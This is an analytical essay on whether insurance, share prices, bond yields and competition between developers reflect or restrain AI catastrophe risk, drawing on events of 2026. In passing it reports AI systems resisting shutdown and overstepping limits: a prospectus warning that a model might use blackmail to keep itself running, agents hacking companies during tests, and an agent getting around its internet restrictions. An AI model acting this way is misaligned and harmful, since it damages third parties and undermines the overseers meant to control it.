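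Life insurers came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well because they had long modelled epidemics, and because rules such as the European Union's Solvency II made them hold capital against one. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. No court has yet tested the blanket exclusions for AI, according to National Law Review, so insurers that rely on them could face similar rulings.

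For cyberattacks, Trout relies mainly on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, but the loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%, according to reports from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Premiums stayed stable for the next two years. A faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, again apparently without much effect on prices.

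These figures show that insurers can handle the cyber losses they have had so far, but are much weaker evidence that they could handle a rarer disaster. An insurer that charged half the right premium for a 1-in-100-year catastrophe would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and its loss ratio would look excellent during those years. In one 2023 model, a 1-in-250-year cyber catastrophe caused $30 billion in insured American losses, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Trout also acknowledges that some of the profits come from careful exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

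Loss ratios for cyber insurance rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent people home to work on poorly protected systems, and counts the losses as a failure to foresee the pandemic's effects. That may be right, but putting the worst years of cyber insurance in a separate category also makes its record look better.

Trout's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how insurers would do with AI. Everyone in the industry has heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, just as everyone had heard of pandemics in 2019. The insurers that lost money in the pandemic were those that had not realised which of their policies would have to pay. More than 90% of insured AI risk is in silent cover, so many insurers probably don't realise which of their policies would have to pay for AI losses. A specialist insurer that covered a few frontier developers for named catastrophes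 would be more like the nuclear pool. It could study each company closely and charge for the uncertainty, but judging by nuclear power, it would also keep its limits low.

### Carpenter's pricing exercise

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a way for insurers to discover their exposure before a disaster happens. The American government would copy an annual exercise that the Treasury has run for terrorism since 2016 under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA).

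Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes a hypothetical terrorist attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings hit and how quickly cloud services return. Insurers estimate the resulting losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. An outside body combines the answers so that the Treasury cannot identify individual companies.

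All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so a version for AI would be cheap to try.

Estimating losses from a specific AI scenario would be most useful for finding silent cover, which is cover for risks that a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes. To estimate the cost of a rogue AI agent shutting down a cloud provider for a week, an insurer would have to work out which of its policies would pay. Insurers that covered business interruption would have benefited from doing the same for lockdowns before they happened in 2020.

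But it would provide only half of what insurers need to set a premium, because they estimate what a disaster would cost, not how likely it is. If the $240 billion attack had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, the expected annual loss would be $240 million, and if the chance were 1 in 100, it would be $2.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would reduce the attention given to the least plausible catastrophes and calm exaggerated fears. It's hard to see how, since the Treasury chooses the scenario and the insurers must accept it.

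If insurers counted only what their own policies would pay, the estimates would also fall as exclusions spread, even though the disaster would be just as bad for its victims. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be global and could trigger one another, which would make them much harder to model than a plane crash in Virginia. They argue that this is a reason to start experimenting, because terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

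To estimate the probability of losses, insurers would need records of how often AI systems fail. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. Insurers could learn a lot from it about common failures, but much less about catastrophes unless developers also reported near misses and insurers could judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

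### What a binding quote would reveal

The price in an insurer's binding offer would be better evidence than an estimate in an exercise, because the insurer would have to pay if it had misjudged the risk. Insurers sell large amounts of cover in layers. One insurer might pay for losses up to $500 million, and another for the part between $500 million and $1 billion. If insurers with strong financial ratings offered a frontier developer a layer from $1 billion to $2 billion, without excluding catastrophes, the offer would show that the market can carry losses of that size. The largest amount of cover reported so far is OpenAI's $300 million.

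The price of a single policy, such as the 6% to 10% of the limit that insurers suggested to Trout, would be harder to interpret. The 10,000 policyholders with one shared cause of loss would pay 9%, although their chance of a loss was only 1%, because most of the premium paid for capital. An insurer that charged a developer 9% might therefore put the chance of a claim at 1%, or at 6% if it had cheaper capital.

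Comparing the prices quoted to different developers would avoid much of this problem. Suppose an insurer offered two developers the same $1 billion layer on the same terms, charging the first $60 million a year and the second $90 million. The capital would cost about the same for both, so the $30 million difference would suggest that the insurer thought a full claim from the second developer was about three percentage points more likely. If insurers quoted every developer the same price, they probably couldn't tell the careful ones from the careless ones.

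## Whether investors put a price on catastrophe

Insurers can refuse to cover a frontier developer, but anyone who buys its shares has to value the whole company, including its risks. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus dealt with risks. SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Mint. Anthropic warned of existential risks and also said that a model might use "blackmail" to "preserve the model's continued operation or access", CBS News reports. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share sales, points out that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public, so a long list alone is weak evidence of unusual danger.

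Investors still bought the shares, which Anthropic priced at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78. On 19 November they closed at $97.17, although the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both fell more than 2% that day. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares. Without those, it was worth about $1.3 trillion.

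Many investors could have read the warnings, thought extinction quite likely, and still had good reason to buy, so their buying doesn't show that they thought it unlikely.

### A danger that selling cannot avoid

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. She could sell her Anthropic shares and buy shares in a supermarket chain, but if AI does kill everyone, those will be worthless too, as will government bonds, gold and cash. She can therefore ignore that outcome when she chooses between investments. If it doesn't happen, Anthropic may be one of the most profitable companies in history.

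Andrews and Farboodi (2025) argue formally in *Pricing Transformative AI* that comparing one asset's price with another's can't reveal how likely investors think extinction is. In a simplified version of their argument, let q be the chance that humanity still exists on some future date. A payment that a company might make on that date is worth q × S today, and a safe payment, such as one from a government bond, is worth q × B, where S and B are what the payments would be worth today if survival were certain. The ratio of the two values is S/B whatever q is.

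Extinction risk should still lower the value of assets in general. If a company will pay its shareholders D next year, the payment grows at a yearly rate g, and investors discount future money at a rate r, the shares are worth

D / (r – g)

An annual payment that starts at $1 and grows 5% a year is worth $33.30 at a discount rate of 8%. If there is also a 1% chance each year that everyone dies, investors should discount the payments by roughly another percentage point, which lowers the value to $25.

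Shares in two companies with the same prospects would both fall to $25, even if one of the companies was creating all the danger. Shares in a company growing at only 2% a year would fall less, from $16.70 to $14.30, because less of its value lies in the distant future. Extinction risk might therefore lower Anthropic's share price more than a supermarket's, but it would lower a fast-growing drug company's just as much.

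This also limits how strong an incentive the share price gives a developer to be careful. If Anthropic made extinction less likely, its shares would be worth more, but so would those of a reckless rival with the same growth.

### Why the fear of extinction should raise interest rates

A risk that lowers the value of all future money should affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save if they expect humanity to die out or AI to make them much richer. Borrowers must then offer more interest to attract savings, so either belief should raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation.

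Economists often write the relationship as

i = ρ + h + γ × c

where i is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, c is the yearly growth in what people consume, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its usefulness as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the rate is 2.5%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 3.5%. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative in the good sense if it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If consumption grew that fast, the rate in this example would be about 31%.

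Chow and colleagues' new evidence is about growth. Using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These observations overlap, and a correlation doesn't establish causation, so they also looked at changes in forecasters' long-term growth expectations and at bursts of valuable patents that should have raised those expectations. They then used inflation forecasts for 89 countries to build a larger set of real interest rates, and found similar results. For extinction, they rely on theory and on earlier research linking mortality to saving. This is weaker support because no economy has faced a risk that would kill all its lenders and borrowers at once.

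In the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning to argue that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive soon, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023.

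Such a rate is good evidence that investors didn't expect doom or an explosive boom within a few years, but it is a poor guide to whether they expected smaller risks. The 2023 survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, is about 0.17% a year and would add only about 0.17 percentage points to the interest rate. That is too small to detect, because nobody knows precisely enough what the rate would otherwise have been.

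Even an investor who was sure that others had underestimated the danger might struggle to profit from that belief. In the example above, an inflation-protected bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $48 at a real rate of 2.5%, and about $35 if there is also a 1% chance of extinction each year. An investor could borrow the bond, sell it and buy it back later (a short sale), and make about $13 if other investors came to share her fear. But if they changed their minds only in the last week before extinction, she would have little time to spend the money. If they never did, she would lose money on the trade for as long as humanity survived.

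One objection to the theory, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. If AI mostly brought cures and new products that nobody can buy today, for example, people might want to save for them, and interest rates might not rise. The objection affects what low rates imply about a boom more than what they imply about extinction.

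A more serious problem is that fear of a disaster humanity survives should lower interest rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will halve everyone's consumption next year, and that people value an extra dollar twice as much when they are that much poorer. They will want savings to fall back on, and their demand for safe bonds will lower the interest rate by about one percentage point. A 1% chance of extinction would raise it by about the same amount. If investors thought the two disasters equally likely, the effects would cancel, and the interest rate would be the same as if investors feared neither.

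### Bond yields after model releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked at how interest rates changed when investors learned something new about AI, so they didn't have to explain the level of rates. Their first version used releases of major models in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. They measured the change in American government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, and averaged the change over 15 release dates.

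Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. For 20-year bonds, random dates produced an average change that large only about 2% of the time. With a narrower window of five trading days on each side, the figure was 11%, which economists would not usually count as significant. Inflation-protected bonds gave similar results, so a change in expected inflation is unlikely to explain the fall.

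In the model, the fall means that each release led investors to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (growth so fast that scarcity disappears), or some combination. Bond prices can't be used to tell doom from bliss, because saved money would be useless in both. If the whole change came from doom and bliss, the average release lowered investors' estimate of their combined yearly probability by about 0.13 percentage points.

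That is hard to attribute to extinction fears alone. Fifteen such reductions would total about 2 percentage points, so unless the fear kept returning between releases, investors must have started with a yearly risk of at least 2%. Over 30 years that would mean a 45% chance of extinction, and real interest rates did not reflect that. Three of the releases also fell within five weeks in November and December 2023, so one fall in yields for an unrelated reason could have been counted three times.

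*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 releases by four developers between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields still fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that, judging by a crowdsourced forecast, were good news about the pace of AI progress. This makes it more convincing that yields were reacting to AI, but the result is harder to reconcile with the theory, under which faster progress should raise yields by bringing both doom and bliss closer.

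Economists disagree about what the fall in yields means. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, but Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which discussed an earlier version of their paper, answered the question in its title with "No". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats the fall as a puzzle. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post that the economists Howard Kung and James Paron collaborated on, suggests that lower yields may not mean lower growth expectations. The investment firm PIMCO thinks AI may lower interest rates by encouraging people to save as a precaution and by improving expectations about government finances (*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*).

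Fear of a survivable disaster would fit PIMCO's precautionary explanation, but the first version of the study found no sign that greater uncertainty about growth explained the fall in yields. None of this supports the claim that investors became more afraid of extinction when a new model came out, because that fear should have pushed yields up.

### Disasters that could ruin one company

Investors can escape a disaster that ruins only one company by owning something else. Suppose the company worth $33.30 a share has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would bankrupt it but leave the rest of the economy intact. Its shares fall to $25, as they did with extinction risk, but other companies' shares stay at $33.30. The same 25% fall would take $325 billion off the value of a developer otherwise worth $1.3 trillion. Shareholders therefore have a strong reason to find out about such risks,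 although limited liability lets them ignore any damage beyond the company's value.

Anthropic's first share price may not have reflected everyone's view of these risks. The company sold only about 7% of its shares, and investors wanted to buy more than $500 billion worth, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. With so few shares available, the most optimistic buyers could largely set the price.

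The shares then fell below $83 on 24 November and briefly reached $73.85 the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* links the fall to worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres. It lists insider sales and cheaper rival models among future risks. Mint mentions public concern about the recent hacking incidents, but only as background. Neither report describes investors selling because they thought a catastrophe had become more likely.

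On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added roughly $195 billion to the company's value.

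The delay probably does not explain all of this. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, says that the index provider MSCI had added Anthropic to its major world indexes, which forces some funds to buy the shares. It also says that an analyst had predicted strong sales growth. Anthropic published research that day on AI's progress with the mathematics behind encryption, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of a breakthrough had circulated over the weekend. The shares were volatile anyway, having risen 24% from their low on 25 November to their close on 27 November.

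Amodei also asked lawmakers to slow down the whole industry, partly by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Investors may have liked rules that would also delay Anthropic's rivals. Still, if the delay had cost shareholders $100 billion, the other news would have had to add $295 billion. The simplest interpretation is that investors didn't expect six weeks to matter much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. There was no sign of that discount on 30 November, but a delay of a year would be a much better test.

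### What event studies could detect

Economists usually measure reactions like this with an event study, which estimates how much a share price would have moved without the news. If a company's shares typically move 1.5 times as much as the market and the market falls 2%, the shares should fall about 3%. If they fall 4%, the extra percentage point may be a reaction to the news. Averaging over many events helps cancel out other influences on the shares.

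This method can't measure how shareholders in OpenAI or Anthropic reacted to the incidents and pauses of July to September 2026, because neither company was publicly traded then. Two listed companies also disclosed incidents. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and Google said on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An event study of Google would have to start from the September disclosure, because investors didn't know about the hacks in May.

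Researchers could learn very little from two incidents. Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion, and its shares typically move 1.5%, or $60 billion, a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. If a hacking incident lowered the company's expected profits by $10 billion, its shares would fall by 0.25%. Researchers would need about 144 such incidents to confidently distinguish that fall from chance. They could detect a $200 billion reaction from a single incident, so an event study is more useful for disasters that threaten a company's survival than for small accidents and near misses.

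If one developer's accident also lowered its rivals' shares, investors would seem to expect the industry-wide backlash that Anthropic warns of in its prospectus. If the rivals' shares rose, investors would seem to expect customers to switch to them. Anthropic's shares reacted somewhat like this to commercial news on 4 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. Most AI shares fell. *Anthropic Aktie* says that Anthropic's fell at first too, but ended the day up 4.1% at $126 as investors began to see its biggest rival's weakness as an opportunity.

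### What borrowing costs could show

Lenders' views would be easier to interpret than shareholders'. A shareholder may accept a risk of ruin for a chance of enormous profits, but a lender gets the same interest however well the company does, so it mainly wants to know whether the company will repay.

Suppose two developers with similar sales and debts borrow for ten years, and the one with the better safety record pays 6% interest while the other pays 6.6%. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a bankruptcy, the gap suggests they think the second developer is one percentage point more likely to go bankrupt each year (0.6% / 60% = 1%). On $50 billion of debt, the second developer would pay an extra $300 million a year. It could justify spending up to that amount on precautions that persuaded lenders to close the gap.

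In practice, no two developers are that similar. OpenAI might have to pay more to borrow than Anthropic because it missed revenue targets, whatever lenders thought about safety. A better test would be how borrowing costs changed just after unexpected safety news, such as a bad report on one developer from independent evaluators. If that developer's costs rose and its rivals' didn't, lenders would be charging it more for being careless.

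Andrews and Farboodi found no significant change in the gap between corporate and government bond yields around model releases, so there was no sign that lenders expected new models to cause a wave of bankruptcies. Because this gap is an average across the whole economy, it can't show what lenders thought about any one AI developer.

A gap between two developers' borrowing costs would also leave out the risk of extinction, since neither developer would repay its debts after one. Andrews and Farboodi hope to study that risk by first comparing risky and safe assets that pay on the same date. Extinction risk cancels out in this comparison, so it could show how investors' expectations of growth had changed. Any change in interest rates that growth couldn't explain might then reflect expectations of doom or bliss. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to ask investors directly, and investors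 would lose nothing by answering carelessly.

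## Whether commercial competition outweighs caution

Investors didn't seem to mind when Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. A much longer delay would be harder, because customers could move to rivals that had kept going. Economists and philosophers have modelled this problem as a race. The events of 2026 give some idea of how well their models describe real developers.

### A race in which care costs speed

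*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of care s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e measures how much it minds losing. A disaster gives every team 0, so the model fits extinction, or at least an accident that ends the whole industry.

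In an example with µ = 1, two developers mind losing as much as they mind a disaster (e = 1), and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose a care level of s = 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.40. A developer that cuts its care to 0.79 raises its chance of winning to about 51% and its expected payoff to about 0.403. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the added danger of a further cut would outweigh the higher chance of winning. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both had taken full care, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.50, with no risk of disaster.

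In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, each developer chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or full care if this comes to more than 1. Five developers with e = 1 would choose s = 0.2, an 80% risk. If they minded losing only half as much, the risk would be 60% with five developers and zero with two. For a company, e depends on the market. It is close to 1 if the winner takes nearly all the customers, and much lower if several developers can make a good living.

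Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. These are the risks of disaster with e = 1 and µ = 1:

| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any developer's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Each knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 83% |

When all developers know each other's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A developer that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a level of care s = 0.1, because if it took more, a rival that took almost none could overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra competitors usually increase the danger too. The exception is when each developer knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win against many rivals.

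In the model, developers choose their level of care once and can't respond to each other or wait for safety research to catch up. The model leaves out courts, insurers, regulators, and customers who would pay more for a reliable product. It also assumes that every disaster is equally bad for everyone. If an accident ruined only the careless winner, its customers would go to the other developers, which would give each developer a reason to take care.

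### Models in which developers can slow down

Waiting protects a developer less when it and its rivals share the same danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser alike, whereas older theories of investment assume that a failed project costs a firm only the money it put in. In this race, a developer that holds back can still be destroyed by a disaster its rival causes, and if there is no disaster, it loses the race.

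Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much faster this makes developers go. He models the period between the first AI that can automate programming and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that is small) by at least

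N × r + κ × (N – 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future money, κ is how much a month's head start improves the chance of winning the main commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a rule slowed all developers equally, none would fall behind, and a month's delay would need to reduce the hazard by only 0.25% to be worthwhile.

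In this example, the racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ at the level that would make developers race that fast, so these figures don't show how strong competition really is. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and on average the contest for customers explains less than half of the gap. The rest comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

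If one of the three developers alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing they spend on capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that care only about profit but can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

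Profit can make firms slow down together, but only if they think the danger is very high. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5%, both prefer to race unless racing carries more than a 5% yearly chance of disaster. This assumes the chance is the same however far ahead of safety research they get. The illustrative developer's 0.2% yearly chance of killing everyone is far below that threshold.

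Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2013 model about information. If firms can hide what their latest systems can do until they release them, each can build up a secret lead, and restraint is harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, while a developer in the 2013 model can use the information only to work out how much care to drop. Real developers can respond to each other, so openness seems more likely to help than to hurt.

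In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, a firm that has fallen behind still races until it catches up. People seem to behave similarly. In the two-player game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. A game is weak evidence about large companies, but it suggests that the developers in second and third place may be more worrying than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a more optimistic model of two countries, in which self-interest alone can favour a moratorium.

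### Anthropic's promises and its computing bills

Trout has come to think that inability to pay damages isn't the main problem at the largest developers. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks the race for market share influences them more. This is only a thought experiment, but Anthropic's recent decisions give his view some support.

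In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is very close to the 2013 model, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and it is the clearest evidence that competition can outweigh caution, because the company itself made its caution depend on its rivals. Anthropic could still choose to pause, however, and it did pause some training later that year.

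Anthropic also tells investors that it has to keep releasing models. In its draft prospectus, quoted by Common Dreams, it calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches "inherent to remaining at the frontier". According to NDTV Profit, the company warns that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default.

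CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the confidential draft, says Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About $414 billion of this, or 80%, was a fixed cost, either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the computing. An agreement with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion was more flexible, since Anthropic could mostly cancel it with 90 days' notice.

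Later totals are higher. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. The two totals measure somewhat different things. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, the published estimates should not be treated as interchangeable because they combine contracts with different terms.

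A developer that owes $100 billion a year under computing contracts and has $120 billion in annual sales can afford a delay that costs it 10% of those sales, because it would still have $8 billion for everything else. A delay that cost 25% would leave it $10 billion short. Common Dreams argues that such contracts create a powerful incentive against any pause, and wants Anthropic to disclose whether its own contracts would let it pause for safety without penalty.

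This argument is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Customers wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, and it treats its computing as a single pool, so if it stopped a training run, it could probably use many of the chips to serve customers. A few weeks without training might therefore cost it little. The main cost would come months later, if customers began to leave for rivals with better models.

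### What developers gave up after the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations in tests since April. The two companies then did the following:

- On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
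- On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far.
- In late September, OpenAI paused more of the work on its most capable models, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.
- On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

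Fudenberg and Koh write that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower development of AI capabilities, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him.

An endorsement requires very little of a chief executive, and OpenAI released a major new model a few days after its August pause. The shelved release is better evidence of caution, because a developer that keeps a finished model off the market gives up sales. But a model that exceeds its authority could also do expensive damage in customers' systems, so OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to withhold it. The evidence would be stronger if a developer withheld a model that its customers wanted and that endangered only third parties.

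The incidents brought some official attention. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the industry, but according to Axios that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Eight states are also suing OpenAI to restrict its testing. There is less sign that the incidents hurt business, since Anthropic's sales still grew by 45% in the same quarter.

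### Liability, reputation, politics or conviction

The timing of the pauses can't show why the companies made them. The July break-in gave OpenAI more reason to fear lawsuits, bad publicity and new laws, and was also new evidence that its agents were dangerous. Each of these would have led to a pause in August. The cause of the September pause is unclear too, because OpenAI's report traced it to the agent that got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed government websites.

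Competition could also explain some of the support for slowing down, because the leading companies keep their lead if every developer slows by the same amount. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect those companies.

Liability for the break-in itself seems the least likely explanation. The damages would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size, and much smaller than the cost of delaying its largest training run. But OpenAI may have feared liability for a worse accident later, and that fear is hard to distinguish from a sincere wish to avoid the accident.

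Internal records could help explain why a company paused training. They might show whether safety researchers asked for a pause before the lawyers and the press office knew about an incident, and whether executives compared the cost of pausing with possible damages or with lost customers. They could also show what the company waited for before it resumed training. If it waited until its models passed a particular test, it was probably worried about the models, but if it waited until the news coverage died down, it was probably worried about its reputation.

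Google's case would be especially useful because it didn't disclose Gemini's May hacks until September. If its records showed that it had restricted Gemini's training in May or June, publicity could not have forced the change, though fear of being found out might have. If it did nothing until September, publicity would be the better explanation.

Researchers could also compare incidents that put different kinds of pressure on a company:

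- An accident that injured a stranger but never reached the news would create liability without much public embarrassment.
- A frightening test result that leaked would do the opposite.
- A near miss that stayed on the company's own computers and remained secret would do neither. A developer that paused for that as long as for a public break-in would probably be acting out of conviction, or concern about the quality of its product.

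Developers would have to report secret near misses to someone before anyone could make the last comparison.

### Who could make Anthropic slow down

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its managers more freedom than most managers have. They must weigh shareholders' interests against the company's mission, which Axios quotes as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors can therefore defend a costly delay as part of their job. But this duty doesn't require caution, because they could also decide that releasing a model serves humanity better.

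Voting control probably matters more. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the voting power, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of the board. Public investors can't force a takeover over the objections of the managers or the Trust, even if they all favour one, and they could hardly remove managers for being too cautious.

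The same arrangement makes it hard to remove managers for being too reckless. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders can overrule the Trust, the obvious check on managers, if Anthropic's employees side with them. He expects the Trust to take control once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Anthropic's caution therefore depends heavily on seven people, any four of whom can decide most ordinary matters.

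Each of those seven founders has at least 230 million shares, worth about $19 billion at the price of the first public sale, so a delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each of them nearly $1 billion. However, Mint reports that a founder can sell or give away up to 98% of those shares before losing a vote. A founder who did that would lose only about $19 million from the same delay and would have just as much say over it. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. If they do, they will have less financial reason to hurry.

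Anthropic's structure reduces the pressure from shareholders but does little about the pressure from competitors. Even without a vote, suppliers still expect payment, customers can leave, and investors can refuse to buy new shares when the company needs more money.

### Why antitrust law complicates a joint slowdown

A joint slowdown would address the pressure from competitors directly, but it could look like the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. If carmakers agreed to delay their new models, customers would wait longer for better cars and the companies would save money on research. AI developers would have to persuade a court that the danger from AI made their agreement different.

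Gan points to Department of Justice guidance that, under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, qualifying joint research and standard-setting get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks his model supports treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Slower research would free some computing to serve existing customers, but they would wait longer for better models. His model can't show whether they would gain overall.

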